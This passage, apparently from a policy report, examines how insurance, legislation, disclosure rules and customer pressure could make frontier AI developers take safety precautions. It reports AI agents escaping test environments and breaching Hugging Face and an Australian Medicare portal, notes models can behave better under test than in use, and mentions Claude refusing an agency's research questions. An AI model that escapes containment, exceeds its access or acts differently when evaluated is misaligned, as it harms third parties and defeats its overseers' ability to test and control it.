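| Conditions of cover | Cyber insurers require a second login step | Evidence that a safeguard works, and a way to check that it is in use |
| Inspection | Nuclear insurers send engineers to plants | Technical staff and access to confidential information |
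| Research on preventing losses | US car insurers founded a road-safety institute in 1959 | Money, scientists and a large share of the market |
| Refusal | Tankers carrying Iranian oil lost their insurance in 2012 and could not unload at most ports | Little data, but a customer that cannot operate without cover |

Pricing is the hardest of these to apply to AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes insurers and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Loss records go out of date at that speed, so the paper suggests pricing partly on tests of how an AI system performs. Testing a model for faults is much cheaper than testing a reactor, but an insurer that relies on tests, like any evaluator, can underestimate the risk when a model behaves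 better under test than in use.

Insurance can encourage safety research in a way that liability cannot. An insurer that covers most of an industry gains when any of its customers adopts a safety improvement, so it has less reason to leave the research to others. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and its standards for electrical equipment are still in use.

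An insurer can influence a customer by refusing cover only if the customer needs it. Ports would not accept an uninsured tanker, but a frontier developer can train its next model without liability insurance. Without liability, there would also be little to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on California's plans, objects to the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs of their accidents.

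Insurance has a mixed record of regulating other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites some studies in which insured firms sometimes caused more routine pollution, and others in which insurance reduced large accidents such as oil spills and storage tank leaks. An insurer that could lose a very large sum on one customer has more reason to watch that customer closely. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.

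### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover nuclear power stations at a price the operators could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now arranges compensation in layers. The first $500 million comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If that runs out, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, a total of roughly $16 billion across the industry. The operators' liability ends there, and any further compensation is up to Congress.

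The second layer gives each operator a financial reason to care how its competitors run their plants. American Nuclear Insurers has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, and their inspections affect what each plant pays. Another insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by its customers. It covers damage to the operators' own plants and supports INPO's inspections.

Nuclear insurers also priced a risk they had hardly any data on. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recounts that in the 1970s insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90%. Trout gives insurers part of the credit, but INPO and the nuclear regulator were also active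 in those years.

CSIS doubts that the scheme would transfer easily to AI. The United States has about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, and an accident has a definite location. A fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of businesses across the economy at once. The comparison fits better when a model escapes during a developer's own tests, as in July, because the accident starts in one company's computers and investigators can usually establish whose model it was.

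### The warning from cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which safeguards worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it did little to make computer systems more secure.

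Cyber insurers had little data because companies kept most attacks secret, and what they had soon became outdated as attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry, which doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers mostly relied on questionnaires to judge a customer's security. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. An insurer that asked for a proper technical inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding rival.

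Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security paid the same premium, so companies had little reason to spend more.

Some insurers even made it harder to learn from attacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that the lawyers insurers provide after an attack sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards failed, because the victims could use that information in court. The insurer then pays less in damages, but nobody finds out what would have prevented the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat these problems, with even less agreement on which safeguards work.

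Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on a few basic safeguards to require. The business has also been profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion, US cyber insurers' losses were only 32 percent of premiums.

Insurers' profits show that they charged enough overall, but not that their customers became safer. Trout's stronger argument is that even a crude premium rises as a company grows, which discourages companies from expanding too fast. That could slow a race between developers. But a careful developer and a careless one of the same size would pay the same premium, so neither would pay less for taking more care.

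Insuring frontier AI resembles cyber insurance in that the risks change quickly and companies report few incidents. It also resembles nuclear insurance, because there are only a few customers and each would need a very large policy. An insurer with six customers of that size could afford to send engineers to all of them, which a cyber insurer with thousands of small customers cannot. The sceptics' arguments therefore apply more strongly to insurance sold to ordinary businesses than to insurance designed for frontier developers.

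Both sides think rules requiring companies to disclose incidents should come first. Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to require incident reports because insurers failed for more than twenty years to collect good data on cyber attacks. Trout thinks disclosure rules would make it harder for insurers and their customers to hide incidents, and so give them more reason to prevent them.

### Cover for businesses that use AI

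Most businesses that use AI have insurance that neither mentions nor excludes it. Insurers call this silent cover. If a company's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, for example, an older policy that covers professional mistakes may pay the claim. Insurers have usually not charged for this risk, which Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn is growing quickly.

Many US insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance on 1 January 2026. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG, for instance, has filed one but says it has no current plans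 to apply it.

Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that clause, a business could lose its cover merely because the person suing it mentioned AI.

Specialist policies cover some of what the exclusions remove. Munich Re has sold one since 2018 that pays if an AI model performs worse than agreed. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. In a small-scale form of regulation by insurance, AIUC insures only businesses that meet its own safety standard, which outsiders check every three months.

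The most detailed map of this market is *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compares 55 threats, from invented answers to agents hijacked by a hidden instruction, with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products or additions to existing policies, 6 older kinds of policy, and 6 sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people separately judged whether the item covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or did not address it.

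Leung and colleagues found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type. Munich Re concentrates on models whose accuracy declines over time, Armilla on invented answers, and Coalition on deepfakes. For many other losses, coverage depends on how a court reads an older policy. The only threat they consider truly new to insurers is that thousands of customers rely on the same few models, so a single fault could make them all claim at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that over 80 percent of deployments depend on just three providers.

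The study probably overstates how much cover exists. The coders worked mainly from public material and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, but the contract itself may be narrower. Bloomberg Law notes that some specialist policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That description could fit almost any large language model.

These policies may make businesses more careful about how they use AI. Insurers now ask applicants for test results and records of human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). The policies have much less influence on the developer. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the previous twelve months' fees, so most of the cost of a faulty model stays with the customer and its insurer. Developers promise to defend customers against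 some copyright claims, but CSIS notes that this promise does not cover deaths, fraud or cyberattacks.

### Cover for frontier developers

Frontier developers mostly have the same kinds of insurance as other large companies. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* lists general liability and cyber policies among them. These would probably pay for many small accidents. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says these policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave several of the worst scenarios uninsured.

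The amounts are also small. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in saying there is a shortage, but Anthropic gives a similar account. In the filing for its stock-market listing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

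OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Google, Microsoft and Meta already use captives for some risks. A captive can set money aside for large losses, but it gives no outsider a reason to inspect the company. If it underprices the parent's risks, the parent's shareholders bear the loss.

### Compulsory cover and a developers' mutual

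Ordinary insurers will probably not start covering AI catastrophes on their own, and developers that underestimate the danger will not ask them to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suspects that overconfidence is common among frontier developers, since the company most willing to race is likely to be the one that most underrates the risk. It therefore proposes a law with four main features:

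- It applies only to the few developers at the frontier.
- Each must carry at least about $2 billion of liability cover for named catastrophic risks.
- The policy may not exclude threats such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.
- The insurer must be financially strong, and it may not be the developer's own captive.

A weaker law, requiring perhaps $100 million of cover from many businesses, would achieve much less. Insurers would compete for the customers, exclude the worst risks and wait to learn about the rest from claims. The largest developers would use their captive insurers.

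Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. In the example above, a fair premium for the same cover would be $2 million. Much of the difference would compensate the insurer for uncertainty, so a developer could save money by letting the insurer learn more about its safeguards.

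Most insurers would probably refuse to provide cover above about $500 million. The government could force them to share the risk in a joint pool, or the developers could form a mutual. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist that they take care. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, adds that a mutual could review its members' incidents and fund shared safety research. Both work for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, though Trout did the research for his paper before joining and without the company's money.

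Like SAFA, a mutual would need its members' secrets and would depend on a few powerful rivals. Its members might also prefer low standards. Under a negligence rule, courts judge a developer by what the industry normally does, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping that norm low. Strict liability would remove this incentive, because the members would pay for the harm whatever the norm was.

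Nuclear power is also a weaker precedent for a mutual than it seems. The nuclear mutual insures its owners' plants, which they would want to protect anyway. The insurers' pool and the shared second layer cover harm to outsiders. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement for AI, which CSIS describes as about $500 million of private cover below an industry fund in the low tens of billions. CSIS would add government money above that, but only after better incident data had shown which losses private insurers could not bear.

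Competition law would be less of an obstacle to a mutual insurer than to an agreement on pace. Trout notes that US law exempts the business of insurance from much of federal antitrust law, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily turn away a rival developer.

At a fair premium, $2 billion of cover would add only $1 million a year to what the developer in the example gains by halving the risk, so the price alone would give it little extra reason to do so. The case for requiring cover depends on the insurer's inspections, conditions and research, and therefore on whether the insurer can hire people who understand frontier models as well as the developers do.

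## What can governments require or encourage?

A government can make every developer in its market take a precaution, including developers that would never promise to. This matters most for precautions that a company avoids because its rivals might not take them. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors one of the bills now before Congress, rejects self-policing for this reason. He said in October that the whole industry faced "too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

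The table lists five tools, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Tool | Example | How it reduces free riding | What a company can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | The White House meeting that produced the Accord | Each company sees its rivals make the same promise | Break the promise |
| Voluntary testing | The US executive order of June 2026 | Government testers may find a danger that the company missed or ignored | Refuse the test |
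| Disclosure duties | California's SB 53 | Customers, courts and rivals can see more of what a company does | Set itself a low standard |
| Binding standards | The EU AI Act | A careless company risks a fine | Release a model before anyone has checked it |
| Licensing | The MONITOR Act, a US bill | A company cannot sell a model that fails | Take risks with the model before applying |

### Meetings and voluntary tests

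Bringing companies together can be enough in an assurance game, where each company would be careful if it expected the others to be, but it does little when a company would gain by cheating.

Voluntary testing lets the government gather some information itself. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, test major new models before and after release. The companies benefit too, because government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons. But either company can withdraw, and CAISI cannot stop a release.

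President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 extended this approach by inviting developers to submit frontier models for a review of up to 30 days (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's best models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been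 legitimate. It mainly objects that the president has taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress, but also that the administration refused to publish the testing framework it finished in August.

Members of both parties asked the Commerce Department which standards and evidence it had used, according to Liccardo's office. In August, several senators wrote to ask what legal authority the administration would rely on for further restrictions. Gillibrand's office published their letter as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

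The threat of another freeze gives developers a strong reason to cooperate with officials but a weaker reason to be careful, because a company that does not know the standard cannot tell which precautions would satisfy it. A published rule would encourage safe practice better, even with a smaller penalty.

### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write its own safety framework, publish it and follow it. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. If it violates its framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

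New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The table compares both laws with the EU AI Act, which goes further.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
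| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same group | Developers of models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

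Disclosure makes it harder for a developer to free ride on the industry's reputation, because outsiders can compare its promises with those of other developers. It also makes breaking a promise more damaging to a company, but the company can avoid that damage by promising less. Neither state requires an outsider to check what companies publish, but Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules.

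The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that only just qualifies as large under SB 53 would lose 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue for one violation.

In the earlier two-firm example, skipping care left a firm 2.5 better off. If a regulator catches one careless firm in four, any fine above 10 removes that gain. If care cost 40 instead of 10, skipping it would leave the firm 32.5 better off, and the fine would have to exceed 130. A flat maximum of $1 million may therefore be enough to make a company file a report on time, but it will not make it delay a valuable model.

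### Binding duties in Europe

The EU AI Act sets some duties that companies cannot define for themselves. Every developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks) must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce any risks that could spread across society, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

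These duties are broad, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet them. Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework, gives the European Commission a report on each new model's risks and brings in outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

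Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their developers. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. That is enough to affect whether companies take expensive precautions, if they expect the Commission to use its powers.

The first test case may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, after their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over such tests, because the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. If they are right, a European regulator could not punish a company for careless experiments before a model's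 release, even if they damage another company.

### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create one. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee tests of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

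| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Models need approval before release | Models must meet government standards |
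| How the government blocks a model | An order against a dangerous model | It refuses approval | The Commerce Secretary forbids release or issues an emergency order |

An independent verification organisation is a private auditor that the government licenses. For the handful of companies at the frontier, the government might do better to run the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch, but adds that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release.

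#### Testing, blocking and pacing

The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could have faced civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the orders could also have covered models that a company uses only internally. That would have mattered in July, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test.

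The July version also had a wider definition of a critical safety incident than SB 53. Under the definition in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, loss of control counts even if no one is hurt. A company in OpenAI's position would probably have had to report the attack.

MONITOR would go furthest in controlling releases. A licence removes most of the reward for rushing, because a developer that skips its tests cannot sell the model. Licensing also gives officials great power. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, perhaps because his family had invested in the first. It wants any restriction to come with public disclosure and court review. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies could at least cite a statute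 when challenging a decision.

SAFE AI is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. CAISI could require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule would solve the main problem with private pacing agreements, because no developer would fall behind domestic rivals by slowing down. Limits on computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capability, because there is no agreed way to measure capability.

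Amodei published a related proposal on 30 November. It might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

#### Liability and timing

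SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which describes Hugging Face's position well. Victims would have a much easier case than under ordinary tort law if they did not also have to prove negligence. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, the bill would also include civil penalties. FRONTIER's penalties, at least in the July version, were for disobeying the government and would not have compensated victims.

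SAFE AI's weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. At the doubled rate of progress that METR measured at Anthropic, 18 months brings as much improvement as three years did before. The July version of FRONTIER gave its new regulator 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

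None of the bills is close to becoming law, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

California may act first. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state published recommendations for new legislation on 18 November. Under these recommendations, the state could order a model shut down in an emergency and cap the computing power that a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers could not avoid such rules by leaving, because they cannot move all their researchers out of California within months. Wiblin is campaigning for the plan and expects a challenge in court.

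### How accidents lead to laws

Accidents can persuade politicians to act quickly. A week after Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, members of Congress introduced two bills, FRONTIER and the AI Kill Switch Act. The second would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Lawmakers could move quickly because they had already done much of the drafting. FRONTIER's core came from a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in early June, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post.

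Australia has had a similar shock. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning a crackdown on AI, the magazine Information Age reported.

A disclosure law in one country cannot prevent this kind of delay in another. Even if SB 53 had covered the breach and OpenAI had reported it within 15 days, the report would have gone to California's emergency services office. Australia needs either a law requiring companies to report such breaches to its own authorities or an agreement that other governments will pass these reports on.

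Laws written after an accident may also focus too narrowly on that kind of accident. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House announced in September, cites the attack on Hugging Face and would produce guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. These guidelines could help prevent another break-in, but they would do little about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

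### Do rules age too quickly?

AI changes faster than legislatures can amend their laws. The EU had to rework its AI Act hurriedly in 2023 to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The thresholds in the table above could also become outdated, because better training methods may let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Governments could put the goal in the law and leave the tests to people who can update them. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to compete with one another and be accountable for real-world results, according to Capitol Releases. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explained that in the June draft that led to FRONTIER, CAISI would decide how much risk was acceptable and the verifiers would report to it at least twice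 a year. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient verifier, CAISI would have to be willing to revoke licences.

The objection is strong against a law that names particular tests or safeguards. Simpler duties, such as telling a victim about a break-in within three days or letting inspectors see internal records, will still make sense after the models change, so the objection is weak against them.

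### Do large firms write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when lawmakers or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Large companies might use their influence to get weak rules, or rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Critics saw an attempt at the first in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would override some state laws. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face did far less damage than that, so to block a model in response, officials would have needed evidence that the next attack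 could be much worse.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. Anthropic replied that the bill contained proposals it had advocated since June. The company has an understandable reason to want narrow criteria, because the government had just frozen its models without publishing any criteria. But a law could protect companies from arbitrary decisions by requiring reasons and allowing appeals, without making officials wait for an imminent catastrophe.

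The industry has not been getting its way on state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on model development for only three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Trahan's November revision of FRONTIER lets stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies evidently influence these bills, but so do voters and campaigners.

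The current laws pose less risk of burdening small rivals, because SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with large revenues. That risk may grow once a regulator exists. If the regulator cannot pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, it will have to rely on the companies' experts to write its standards.

### Can companies lower a bar they set themselves?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act borrowed the idea of a safety framework from AI companies. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though it made that change in its voluntary policy and not in the framework it keeps to comply with the law.

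More than a dozen organisations raised this problem in a September letter to the Senate and asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, published the letter (ARI, 2026).

Even so, the state laws require companies to disclose changes they might otherwise have made quietly. If a law banned companies from weakening their frameworks, they would promise as little as possible from the start. A better solution is for a regulator to set minimum requirements that rise over time, as the July version of FRONTIER would have allowed, and leave companies free to exceed them.

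### Safe harbours

Governments can also reward companies that meet a recognised standard. One way is a safe harbour, a rule that protects these companies from some or all legal penalties. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. The EU's code of practice has a milder effect. A company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission can take that into account when it sets a fine.

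A safe harbour encourages companies to take care by giving them legal certainty in return. It could also make them more willing to report near-misses, if the protection depended on prompt reporting. The danger is that companies will do only what the standard requires.

The two-firm example shows how this could happen. Suppose liability has raised a firm's own loss from an accident to 80. Full care costs 10 and removes a 15 percent chance of an accident, which is an expected loss of 12, so the firm takes full care. Now the government offers a safe harbour to firms that meet a weak standard, which costs 3 and lowers the chance of an accident by only 3 percentage points. A firm that meets the standard no longer has to compensate victims, so its own loss from an accident falls back to 50.

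| Choice | Cost of care | Firm's expected loss from accidents | Total for the firm | Expected loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | 3 less than the standard, so 0 | 15% × 80 = 12 | 12 | 75 |
| The weak standard only | 3 | 12% × 50 = 6 | 9 | 60 |
| Full care | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The firm now does best to meet the weak standard and nothing more, and outsiders, who lose 500 in an accident, are worse off than if the government had offered no protection at all. (The outsiders' losses here leave out any compensation they receive.)

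The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", would give a developer's other duties real consequences. A narrower safe harbour for companies that follow a standard could still be useful. It might reduce fines but leave victims free to sue. It might also expire unless the regulator renews the standard each year, and exclude any company that knew of a danger the standard had missed.

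## What can customers, investors, employees and the public do?

Under pressure from the people it depends on, a developer may take a precaution that no law requires. Customers can write the precaution into a contract, investors can ask about it before they buy shares, and employees can refuse to work without it. Campaigners can damage the reputation of a company that leaves it out. All of these groups put pressure on AI companies in 2026, though one powerful customer pushed for fewer safeguards.

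### Customers

A bank cannot see how a developer runs its internal tests, but it can refuse to sign a contract until someone qualified has examined them. The contract could require the developer to hire an outside auditor to check its monitoring and to report serious incidents, including those involving unreleased models. It could also let the bank end the contract without penalty if the developer weakens its safety framework. Terms like these could have covered OpenAI's July tests.

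A developer will agree to an audit clause only if losing the customer would hurt its business. Two business customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so the two may have paid more than $3 billion in six months. Either could probably get an audit clause, but a small firm could get one only if many small firms asked for the same clause.

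Customers also have to want the precaution, even though most of its benefit may go to other people. So far they seem to choose mainly on price and quality. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models (which anyone can download and run) processed more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 percent in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so many customers will pay more for a model they prefer. Neither figure shows that customers pay extra for safeguards that mainly protect other people.

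### What an ISO certificate covers

A customer without its own experts can ask for a certificate. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 on how an organisation should manage AI. The standard requires the organisation to assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, keep records and correct what goes wrong. An outside firm audits the organisation, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and checks again each year.

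The certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk and that an outsider has examined it, but not that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities, and the company decides how much risk to accept. A certificate also has a defined scope, which might include the product a customer buys but not the company's research.

Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. In August 2026 it admitted that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. The certificate may still be useful, since a company with worse records might never have found the gap. But a buyer worried about weapons or loss of control would learn more from an auditor who had tested the safeguards directly.

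### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that wording, and the company refused.

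The department did not want a private supplier to decide how it could use technology it had bought. It also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The concern is reasonable, but the department could have addressed it by buying from another supplier.

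The government went much further. As Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* recounts, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The contract's full value was little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year, so the company could afford to lose it. The label was more damaging because it also applied to military contractors. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

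Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that she accepted that the department was free to choose its supplier but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government.

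On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that this law does not require a bad motive. The department may therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

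The second designation was still in force in early December, and no decision had appeared on Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic made the request on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

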